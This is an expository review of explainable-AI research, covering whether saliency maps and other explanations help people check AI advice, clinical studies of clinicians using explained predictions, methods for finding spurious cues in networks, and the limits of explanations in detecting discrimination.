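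Even in a maze, a valid path confirms the answer, but a path that crosses a wall shows only that the explanation is wrong, since there might be another way through. Small changes to the question can also remove the benefit. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld expect that showing a path to the recommended exit would help very little, while showing the shortest paths to all three would help a lot.

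Explanations can expose bad reasoning. If a network diagnoses lung cancer and the saliency map highlights something outside the lung, a doctor should become suspicious. Fok and Weld accept that this sometimes works, but they give two reasons why it often fails. A network can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, as with the film review, or right for a reason that looks bad, in which case the doctor may reject a correct diagnosis. And a doctor who spots a mistake still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

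To support the argument, Fok and Weld compiled 29 experimental conditions from published studies. In eight of them, people given AI advice and explanations outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. In three of those eight, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did so too, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. Fok and Weld judge that the explanations allowed people to verify the answer in all of the other five, but in none of the remaining 24 conditions.

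This pattern is weaker evidence than a planned experiment would provide, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were public. The successes and failures also came from different kinds of tasks. Four of the five successes involved answering questions and the fifth involved mazes, while most of the failures involved predictions such as reoffending, income or fraud, where no explanation could have settled the answer. The table therefore supports the claim that joint gains occur where people can check answers, but it gives less support to the claim that a better explanation would produce those gains on a given task.

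The argument also makes faithfulness, which many of the tests above measure, largely irrelevant to a single decision. A correct path through a maze is just as useful if a separate program drew it and the network reached its answer another way. However, Fok and Weld limit their claim to people who use a system's advice to decide individual cases. A developer looking for a bug, or an auditor checking a system before its release, needs to know how the network will behave on other inputs, so an explanation that misdescribes the network would mislead them even if it helped them verify one answer.

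### The average effect of explanations

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles in a meta-analysis. All of them tested people on classification tasks, with feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples as explanations. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, Haag expressed every result as a standardised mean difference:

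difference = (average accuracy in one group − average accuracy in the other) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 means that one group scored 5 points higher than the other.

People who received AI advice with explanations did better than people who had no support by 0.52 (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76), or about 5 points in this example. That figure includes the benefit of the advice itself. They did better than people who received the same kind of advice without explanations by only 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16), or about 1 point. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations did better than about 54% of people who received advice alone, where 50% would mean explanations had no effect.

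Even this estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of many participants from the analysis. The benefit of explanations was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those at low risk, and the last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15).

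The type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimates were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, with margins wide enough that all three could be equal. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task, and that its type alone doesn't determine whether it does. Haag did not sort the studies by whether people could verify the answers, so the meta-analysis does not directly test Fok and Weld's argument. But a small average effect is roughly what they would predict, since they think these types of explanation rarely let people verify an answer.

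A small gain in accuracy also doesn't prove that explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Fok and Weld point out that when a system is more accurate than its users, anything that persuades them to follow it more often will raise their accuracy, even if they follow its mistakes as well. Letting the system decide alone could then be more accurate still.

### Doctors with and without explanations

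In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation* (2024), Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, many still in training, to grade brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. For each scan, the doctors gave their own answer, could change it after seeing the network's answer, and could change it again after seeing a saliency map. The researchers chose SmoothGrad to make the maps because it scored best out of 16 methods on their measure of faithfulness.

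The doctors' average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the network's answer, and 88.5% when they also saw the saliency map. The increase from adding the map was not statistically significant, and the network alone scored 88.0%, so the doctors using it did not clearly outperform it. After seeing the network's answer, the doctors changed 44 of 759 decisions, always to agree with it, and 36 of these changes were correct. After seeing the maps, they changed only 13 decisions, nine correctly and four incorrectly.

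The maps had limited opportunity to help in this experiment, because the network was wrong on only three of the 25 scans and the doctors had already committed to an answer twice before seeing a map. Still, the doctors' ratings of how closely each map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10, suggest that better timing would not have solved the problem. The map for one correct prediction scored 3.1, while the map for one incorrect prediction scored 6.7, although Jin and colleagues question whether the official diagnosis for that second scan was right. A doctor who used the maps to decide which predictions to believe would have misjudged both. Jin and colleagues conclude that the maps showed which parts of a scan the network had used but did not include explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that could reveal a mistake.

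Performance figures influenced the doctors' trust more than explanations did. Their average trust rating rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw how accurate the network had been on test scans. It was 6.6 after they had used the network with explanations on all 25 scans.

Nicolson and colleagues used explanations that resemble a clinician's reasoning. Their network estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image by comparing parts of the image with parts of images from its training data. Ten clinicians had an average error of 23.5 days when judging by eye, 15.7 days with the network's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and with ten participants the study could have detected only a large effect.

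Individual clinicians differed widely from the average. One agreed with the network 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without. The clinicians who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve, but nothing the researchers knew beforehand, including age and experience, predicted who they would be. Explanations slightly raised the clinicians' confidence in their own estimates but didn't significantly change their trust in the network or their reliance on it.

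*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a more encouraging result. Its 76 dermatologists had an average accuracy of 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with explanations as well, a statistically significant difference. These averages give equal weight to melanomas and harmless lesions. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The result suggests that explanations can help experts, but it is a weaker finding than a joint gain, which would also require the dermatologists to beat the AI system working alone.

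The kind of explanation may matter more in medical imaging than Haag's averages suggest. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Saliency maps and other feature attributions often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations based on examples or medical concepts were associated with better decisions in several studies. Ud Din and colleagues call this research methodologically fragile and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as at high risk of bias.

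Clinicians' opinions of an explanation can also be a poor guide to how they use it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tracked where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while treating a mannequin in a simulated ward. The doctors chose doses of two treatments after seeing an AI recommendation and four explanations. They looked at the AI screen more when the recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations compared with 704 for safe recommendations. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The doctors did not look appreciably more at the explanations, which might have shown them what was wrong, although the study was too small to rule out a modest increase. Their ratings of each explanation's usefulness were unrelated to how much they had looked at it.

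### How explanations can increase overreliance

An explanation can do harm if people take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs and a suitability score supposedly produced by an algorithm. For three of the applicants, the score was 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected the score.

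The researchers designed the charts so that participants could notice the errors. For example, one chart showed English skills and the final grade counting against an applicant whose CV listed fluent English and an above-average grade. But participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who did not. The charts made little difference when the scores were accurate. Participants who saw the charts also felt that they understood the algorithm better.

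Hunsicker and colleagues had expected the opposite, and the result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating. The correct scores were also only the average judgement of six graduate students. Nevertheless, the experiment adds to Fok and Weld's argument, because it suggests that information that could expose an error is of little use if people do not check it against the original material. The charts contained enough information to raise suspicion, but to use it participants had to go back to the CV and compare five items, and even then they would not have known the correct score.

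Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to separate the helpful effects of explanations from the harmful ones. They asked 200 people to judge whether used cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI system's answer, and then gave a final answer. About half also saw SHAP scores for the car's features. The system was normally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it give wrong answers. They counted how often people switched from a correct first answer to the system's wrong one.

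Explanations made the system seem more transparent, and people who found it more transparent were less likely to make these harmful switches, other things being equal. But these people also tended to consider the system more competent and hold it more responsible for the decision, and both attitudes went with more harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable effects on helpful switches, where someone dropped a wrong first answer for the system's correct one.

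This could plausibly account for the small average effect of explanations, since some people use them to check the advice and others use them as an excuse not to check. However, the evidence is partly correlational. The researchers assigned the explanations at random, but they measured perceived transparency, competence and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, so people who had followed the system for other reasons might then have described it as competent.

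### Answering first and making checks cheaper

One remedy for accepting advice without thinking is to make people think before they see it. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues proposed several ways to do this, which they called cognitive forcing. A system can delay its advice, show it only on request, or require users to commit to their own answer first. According to Spillner and colleagues, the 2021 study found that answering first reduced overreliance more than explanations did. Two other research groups also reported benefits from answering first. In one experiment, it made veterinary radiologists less likely to agree with the AI system, and in the other, it improved the accuracy of people working with a system.

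Spillner and colleagues tested this remedy in their experiment on student dropouts. Participants saw 15 student records, and the simulated system was wrong about four of them, which made it about as accurate as people had been in a pilot study. Half of the participants had to answer before seeing the system's advice. Half of each group saw the three features that best supported that advice.

Answering before seeing the system's advice significantly increased overreliance, whether or not participants saw explanations, and the explanations had no significant effect on overreliance. Participants who answered first were 67% accurate before they saw the advice. Final accuracy across the whole experiment was 73%, the same as the system's own, so people working with the system did no better than the system alone. Explanations raised self-reported trust among participants who answered first and slightly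 lowered it among the others.

It is unclear why this experiment contradicts the earlier ones. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put effort into a case became more open to the system's view. The stakes were imaginary, and the explanations came from fixed rules, so they could not reveal any systematic weakness. The result at least shows that answering first is not a dependable safeguard. Whether it helps may also depend on what people can do when the system disagrees with them. Someone who has made an uncertain guess about a student and cannot test either answer could reasonably accept the system's.

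Making answers easier to check addresses that difficulty more directly. Fok and Weld's maze example is similar to an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlighted paths did produce a joint gain. Fok and Weld draw on that work to argue that an explanation doesn't need to prove the answer, as long as it makes checking sufficiently easier. They expect even a drawing of 90% of a path to help, because the person would have to search only for the last part. On this view, people overrely partly because checking an answer can take nearly as long as doing the task themselves, and they are more likely to check when it takes only a few seconds.

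The same reasoning suggests different designs for other tasks. A system that answers questions about a long document can show the passage that contains the answer. When several answers are possible, it can present evidence for and against each instead of justifying a single recommendation, which also keeps the user involved in the decision. Fok and Weld also mention interactive explanations, in which users ask for the details they need, but warn that these take more time and can strengthen existing biases.

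For many of the decisions that motivate explainable AI, people cannot check the system's answer in time, however the system is designed. Nobody can verify today whether a defendant will reoffend next year. In such cases, it can help to know when the system tends to be wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of experienced photographers, who usually leave the exposure to the camera but override it in snow, where they know it errs. Similarly, someone who knows that a system rarely raises false alarms can accept its positive results and examine the negative ones more closely. Both strategies require evidence of how the system has performed on many earlier cases, but not an explanation of the individual decision.

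## Can explanations reveal that a network relies on irrelevant cues?

Developers or auditors usually do the looking for spurious cues, and they can study many cases instead of a single piece of advice. Ordinary testing often misses such cues because, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out, test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data. Explanations have exposed several networks that relied on spurious cues, and researchers often cite these cases as evidence that explanation methods work.

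### Snow, source tags and X-ray markers

Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, deliberately built one of the best-known examples of a classifier that relies on an irrelevant cue. They trained a logistic regression, which took its inputs from an early layer of the Inception network, to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light area at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

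They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier took a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Ten students trusted it to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

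The explanations probably helped, but the conditions were favourable. The students already knew about spurious correlations, and the two mistakes were strong hints. The study also had no group that looked at the photographs a second time without the explanations.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested people without such training. A text classifier had learned to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, partly from authors' names and message headers. It was right on 94.0% of test posts but only 57.3% of web pages on the same subjects. The researchers then removed many of these words from the training posts and trained a second version, which was right on 88.6% of test posts and 69.0% of web pages. Anyone choosing by test accuracy would therefore have picked the worse classifier. Online workers who compared explanations from both versions usually chose the better one. Their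 task was easier than most auditors' because they could compare two classifiers and the misleading cues were words they could read.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a cue that nobody had planted when they compared a neural network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Both were trained on a public collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well. In heat maps made with LRP, the network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag.

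The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision but barely changed the network's. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The model that relied on the tag in this famous case was therefore not a neural network, although the network turned out to use a spurious cue of its own.

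Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that these groups had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. They then trained their own networks in the same way, using 408 COVID-19 images from publications and websites and 112,120 other images from one American hospital. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from a Spanish region.

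Saliency maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the image edges, and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a COVID-19 image and another image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker typical of COVID-19 images and fell for the other. These changes were significantly larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of an image, which imitates a difference in how the two sources positioned their patients, also raised the predicted odds.

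The test on outside data had already shown that something was wrong, and the explanations helped identify it. But outside data would not expose every irrelevant cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex about as well on X-rays from the other source, so a shortcut based on sex might keep working in a new hospital.

A later comparison of COVID-19 networks, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, reports saliency maps that highlight heart monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations, and calls these "possibly" shortcuts. This caution is justified because, in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, maps highlighted a conspicuous object whether or not it had predicted the label during training. A highlighted wire is a reason to erase the wire and run the network again, but without that test the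 highlighting shows little about what the network relies on.

### Comparing many explanations at once

Someone who looks at only a few maps can easily miss a cue that occurs in some of the pictures. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, a random sample of ten will include no tagged photographs about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If a cue occurs in one picture in a hundred, a random sample of 100 will include no pictures with the cue about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

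Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the heat maps for a whole collection of pictures. SpRAy computes a map for every picture of a class, shrinks the maps to the same small size, and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. Spectral clustering builds a matrix from the similarities between maps and computes its eigenvalues, numbers that reflect how the maps fall into groups. Four completely separate groups would give exactly four eigenvalues of zero, so a large jump after the fourth-smallest eigenvalue suggests four groups. A person then looks at each group to see what its maps have in common.

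For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures. The maps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other surroundings in another. The other two groups contained the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Here SpRAy recovered a cue the researchers had already noticed in individual maps.

It also revealed one group of maps in which the neural network was using the padding around photographs to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had not noticed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network accepts only square pictures, so software had padded the borders of the photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the way the software padded the pictures strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

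SpRAy compares where the highlighting falls, which is presumably why the tag formed two groups. A cue that can appear anywhere in a picture would be harder to find this way. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) addresses cues that are unknown and vary from picture to picture. It also describes an earlier method that compares a network's maps with those of another network trained to predict the suspected cue. That method can measure reliance automatically, but only on a cue someone already suspects.

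Another method groups explanations by meaning instead of position. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the moments of a recording that explain a classifier's decisions. Several audio-language models describe these clips, and a language model lists the concepts that recur. A person then checks the list for irrelevant concepts. In tests with planted correlations, this reliably revealed shortcuts such as using laughter to predict applause. The person does not have to guess the cue in advance, but the method can only find cues that the audio-language models can describe.

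*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) cites a network that predicted the response to chemotherapy from breast scans by remembering patients' anatomy. It also cites foundation models for pathology that had memorised which medical centre an image came from. These models are large networks that developers adapt to many tasks on tissue images. A centre's typical staining or scanning would be hard to see in a heat map, because it could affect the whole image. The paper argues that researchers lack ways to prove an explanation wrong, and presents a prototype for testing the parts of an explanation one by one.

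*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) reports that most researchers still use explanations to describe a finished model and rarely use them during training to stop the model from learning a misleading signal.

### Planted cues and missing suspicions

In the cases above, somebody found a cue, so these cases do not show how often people examine explanations and miss one. To measure that, researchers have to plant cues themselves.

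Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network on images that placed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds. They compared the maps of 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that marked only the background, on a visual similarity scale where identical pictures score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, which suggests that most of the maps reflected the network's reliance on the background.

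People used this evidence less than one might hope. The researchers asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both.

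Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the classifier. Participants more firmly rejected classifiers with other faults, such as wrongly labelled training pictures or randomised weights, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Judging by wrong predictions would not expose a network whose predictions look right because the irrelevant cue is still present. Everyone in the experiment saw maps, so the results also cannot show how much the maps contributed to the lower ratings.

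These participants could at least see pictures that contained the cue. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user does not know what to look for. They used hand X-rays labelled by stage of bone development, knee X-rays labelled by severity of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each training set, they added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to only one class.

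They checked that the networks relied on the cue by adding it to pictures that a network had assigned to other classes. For a cue linked to class c, the spurious score is

score = P( answer is c after adding the cue | answer was not c before )

Networks that scored above 0.85 counted as reliant, and those below 0.1 for every cue and class counted as clean.

The researchers then compared saliency maps in three ways. To test whether the maps revealed a known cue, they compared a reliant network's map for a picture containing the cue with an ideal map that marked only the cue. To test for false alarms, they compared the clean network's map for a picture containing the cue with the same ideal map. To imitate a user who has no pictures with the cue, they compared the two networks' maps for ordinary pictures. The table gives the average similarities for hand X-rays.

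| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: reliant network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: clean network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Tag: the two networks, ordinary pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Blur: reliant network and ideal map | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: the two networks, ordinary pictures | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |

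The maps marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they marked it almost as much when the network did not. For dog breeds, the clean network's gradient map was closer to the ideal map than the reliant network's (0.76 versus 0.71). An auditor who saw a highlighted tag could therefore easily conclude that a network relied on it when it did not.

Blur was much harder to detect. Across all three datasets, maps from networks that relied on blur had a similarity of at most 0.35 to the ideal map. Even a perfect map would only highlight the background, without showing that the network relied on its blur.

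The results for ordinary pictures are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal a network's reliance on the cue when the cue is absent from the picture, but three of the methods produced maps that differed considerably between the two networks. This difference helps only if someone can recognise it as a sign of a spurious cue. An auditor normally has only one network, with no clean version to compare it with, and two clean networks might also produce different maps.

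For the second family of explanations, concept activation, the researchers used TCAV. When they supplied tagged or striped pictures as the concept, TCAV detected the networks' reliance on those cues and raised no false alarms on clean networks. It struggled with blur even when they tested for it directly. When they supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between reliant and clean networks, so a user who did not think to test for the hospital tag would get no warning.

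The third family ranks training pictures by their influence on a prediction. It estimates how the error on a test picture x would change if a training picture z counted slightly more during training:

influence = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the error, ∇L its gradient with respect to the weights, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. This matrix is very large for a deep network, so Adebayo and colleagues computed the influences on a simpler model trained to imitate the network. For a tagged test picture, the most influential training pictures had tags more often if the network relied on tags. But an auditor would have to choose a tagged picture and notice the tags among the results. A common check on such rankings is whether the top pictures belong to the same class as the test picture. Networks that relied on tags scored better on this check, so it could create false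 confidence.

Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated dog breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5. Among those who did not know which irrelevant cues might be present, the median rating of the network that relied on irrelevant cues was 3 with any of the explanations and 4 with predictions alone. The explanations seem to have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the network. Among those who knew about the possible cues, the median was 2 with TCAV but still 3 with SmoothGrad or influential examples.

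### Signs that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations can contain more information about unknown cues than people manage to extract. They criticised the similarity measures as hard to interpret. In one of their toy examples, a heat map of pure noise scored 0.965 on the test for known cues, while a perfect map scored 1.

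Cardozo and colleagues replace the human observer with a classifier, which receives one explanation at a time and decides whether the network behind it relies on a spurious cue. The score is the classifier's accuracy on networks it has not seen before, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They used two collections of computer-drawn shapes and tested three cues, which were a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. For each cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for the final test.

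With integrated gradients, the classifier's accuracy was between 72% and 83% on the first collection and between 99% and 100% on the second. On the second collection, it remained above 98% even for pictures without the cue from classes unrelated to it. People saw nothing suspicious in these maps. Learning a shortcut apparently also changes how a network processes pictures without the cue.

This is good evidence that the information exists, but it does not yet give an auditor a usable tool. The classifier was trained on 70 networks that relied on the same cue it later had to detect, so the cue was unknown only to the imagined human user. Someone with a single medical network and no idea what might be wrong could not assemble such a training set. A developer who regularly trains similar networks could plant various likely cues and build a detector for those, but this experiment does not show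 whether the detector would also recognise a cue the developer had not planted.

### Clinicians and a biased model

In medicine, the person who sees the explanation is often a clinician treating a patient rather than an auditor. The US Food and Drug Administration has called for models to be as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review their reasoning, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether such a review would catch a serious fault.

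The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states took part in the online experiment. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were present. The first two cases came without AI predictions, the next six with them, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from systematically biased models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

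One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI and changed as follows.

| Model | Predictions alone | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps slightly increased the benefit of a sound model, but most of the harm from a biased one remained. Healthcare Dive reports that the small reduction in harm was not statistically significant. Much of the harm came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that patients did not have.

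Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought the explanations made it obvious that the model focused entirely on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, and expected participants to stop relying on it. The clinicians may have had little reason to be suspicious, since AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' characteristics. A highlighted collarbone also does not show that the model is estimating age. To work that out, a clinician would have needed to compare cases or change the age and see how the prediction changed, but the survey offered only a few cases with fixed predictions. An online survey may not reflect how carefully clinicians work with real patients, but clinicians on a busy ward would be unlikely to have more time to investigate.

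### From a suspicion to a test

The successful investigations found cues that people could see and name, such as snow, a source tag or a marker on an X-ray. But seeing a cue does not always make people doubt a prediction. Jabbour's clinicians saw heat maps of bones and still followed the predictions. DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect their networks because they knew how the data had been collected and had seen performance fall on outside images. When nobody suspects a network, comparing explanations across a whole collection can give people a reason to, as it did with the padded aeroplanes.

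A heat map can highlight something the network does not rely on, so researchers need to test a suspected cue by changing the input. The evidence that networks relied on the source tag, the padding and the X-ray markers became convincing when researchers changed these cues and the output changed too. The heat maps helped by narrowing a huge number of possible changes to a few worth trying.

Auditors can also start with interventions instead of saliency maps. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, do this. They trained eight models, two of them neural networks, to predict outcomes for stroke patients, and made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others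 had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary value of a variable such as blood pressure. GPT-6 Astra could choose inputs and see the resulting predictions, but it could not see the models' weights or the original data.

It audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs on flawed copies. In 68 of those 69 runs, it listed the flaw first among the problems it found. All three misses involved the smallest of the reversed effects. A conventional program that Liu and Yang wrote to look for these kinds of flaw found all 24 flaws.

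The language model also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang set in advance. Most of these failures described something that was in the model but too small to pass, while 15% of all checkable reports described something the program could not find. Even for the eight clean models, 21 of 24 runs listed at least one problem. Liu and Yang therefore suggest using the language model to propose problems and a program to test each one before a person reads it.

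Each proposal is a specific claim about how the output changes, so testing it requires only more queries. This makes a false alarm much easier to dismiss than a suspicious patch on a heat map. Missed flaws are a harder problem. The planted flaws were large, and the instructions to GPT-6 Astra listed the three kinds to look for, so its success does not show that it would find a kind that nobody had described to it.

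## Can explanations reveal discrimination against people?

A network can pick up race or sex as a spurious cue, like the snow behind a husky, but detecting discrimination requires more than finding such a cue. People use "bias" for at least three faults. A lender's model might produce unequal outcomes, approving one group less often than another. It might use a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law or a norm forbids using in decisions. Or it might use a proxy, which is a permitted feature, such as a postcode, that carries information about a protected attribute. An explanation of one decision can reveal the use of a protected attribute and provide part of the evidence needed to identify a proxy, but it cannot reveal unequal outcomes.

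### What one decision can show

Unequal outcomes are a matter of rates. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, describe three common standards. Independence requires equal approval rates:

P(approved | group A) = P(approved | group B)

Separation requires both groups to have equal approval rates among applicants who would repay, and also among those who would not. Sufficiency requires approved applicants to repay equally often in both groups, and refused applicants to have been equally likely to repay if approved. A model generally cannot meet all three standards at once, so someone has to choose between them on ethical grounds. Each standard compares many decisions, so even a good explanation of a single refusal reveals almost nothing about whether the model meets it.

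A model's use of a protected attribute is easier to see if the attribute is among the inputs. A faithful attribution can give it a score, and a counterfactual can show that the model would have approved a rejected woman's loan if her sex had been entered as male. But a score of zero for one applicant does not rule out discrimination, because the model might use sex only in borderline cases. Developers can also leave protected attributes out of the inputs, an approach called fairness through unawareness. As *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) points out, any model that never receives the attribute meets this standard, even if other features reveal it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the name on a résumé and a person's browsing history as examples of such features.

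*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines a proxy as a part of a model that influences the output and is also statistically associated with the protected attribute. An explanation can provide evidence of the influence, but evidence of the association has to come from elsewhere, such as data on who lives in each district. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) therefore includes background knowledge in its method for explaining proxy discrimination. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) treats whether a proxy's use is wrong as a separate, normative judgement. For instance, a lender might be able to justify using income even if average incomes differ between groups.

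Text contains so many potential proxies that deleting the obvious ones achieves little. *Bias in Bios* (2019) removed explicit gender indicators from professional biographies, and a neural network could still predict the person's gender with 68.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave nine language models résumés that differed only in a passage about community work, activities and interests. On average, the models identified the intended ethnic or cultural background 75.7% of the time. When the hints were faint, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69.0% across models.

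Yet the models' suitability scores for minority and Anglo applicants differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100. A model can evidently infer someone's background without using it in any detectable way, so finding that information inside a model does not prove discrimination.

### A gap that explanations miss

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. Eighty of the A applicants live in district 1 and 20 in district 2. For group B the numbers are reversed. The model approves everyone in district 2 and nobody in district 1. It therefore approves 20% of group A and 80% of group B, even though group membership is not one of its inputs.

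Let d be 1 for district 2 and 0 for district 1, and let g be the applicant's group. The model is

f(d, g) = d

Changing g never changes the output, so its gradient and integrated gradients score are zero. Its Shapley value is also zero if the method fills in absent features without regard to the ones present, because adding g to any set of features changes nothing. An A applicant from district 1 gets an output of 0, compared with an average of 0.5, and the district receives the whole difference of −0.5. A counterfactual shows that living in district 2 would have secured the loan. All these explanations are faithful, and a B applicant from district 1 would receive the same ones.

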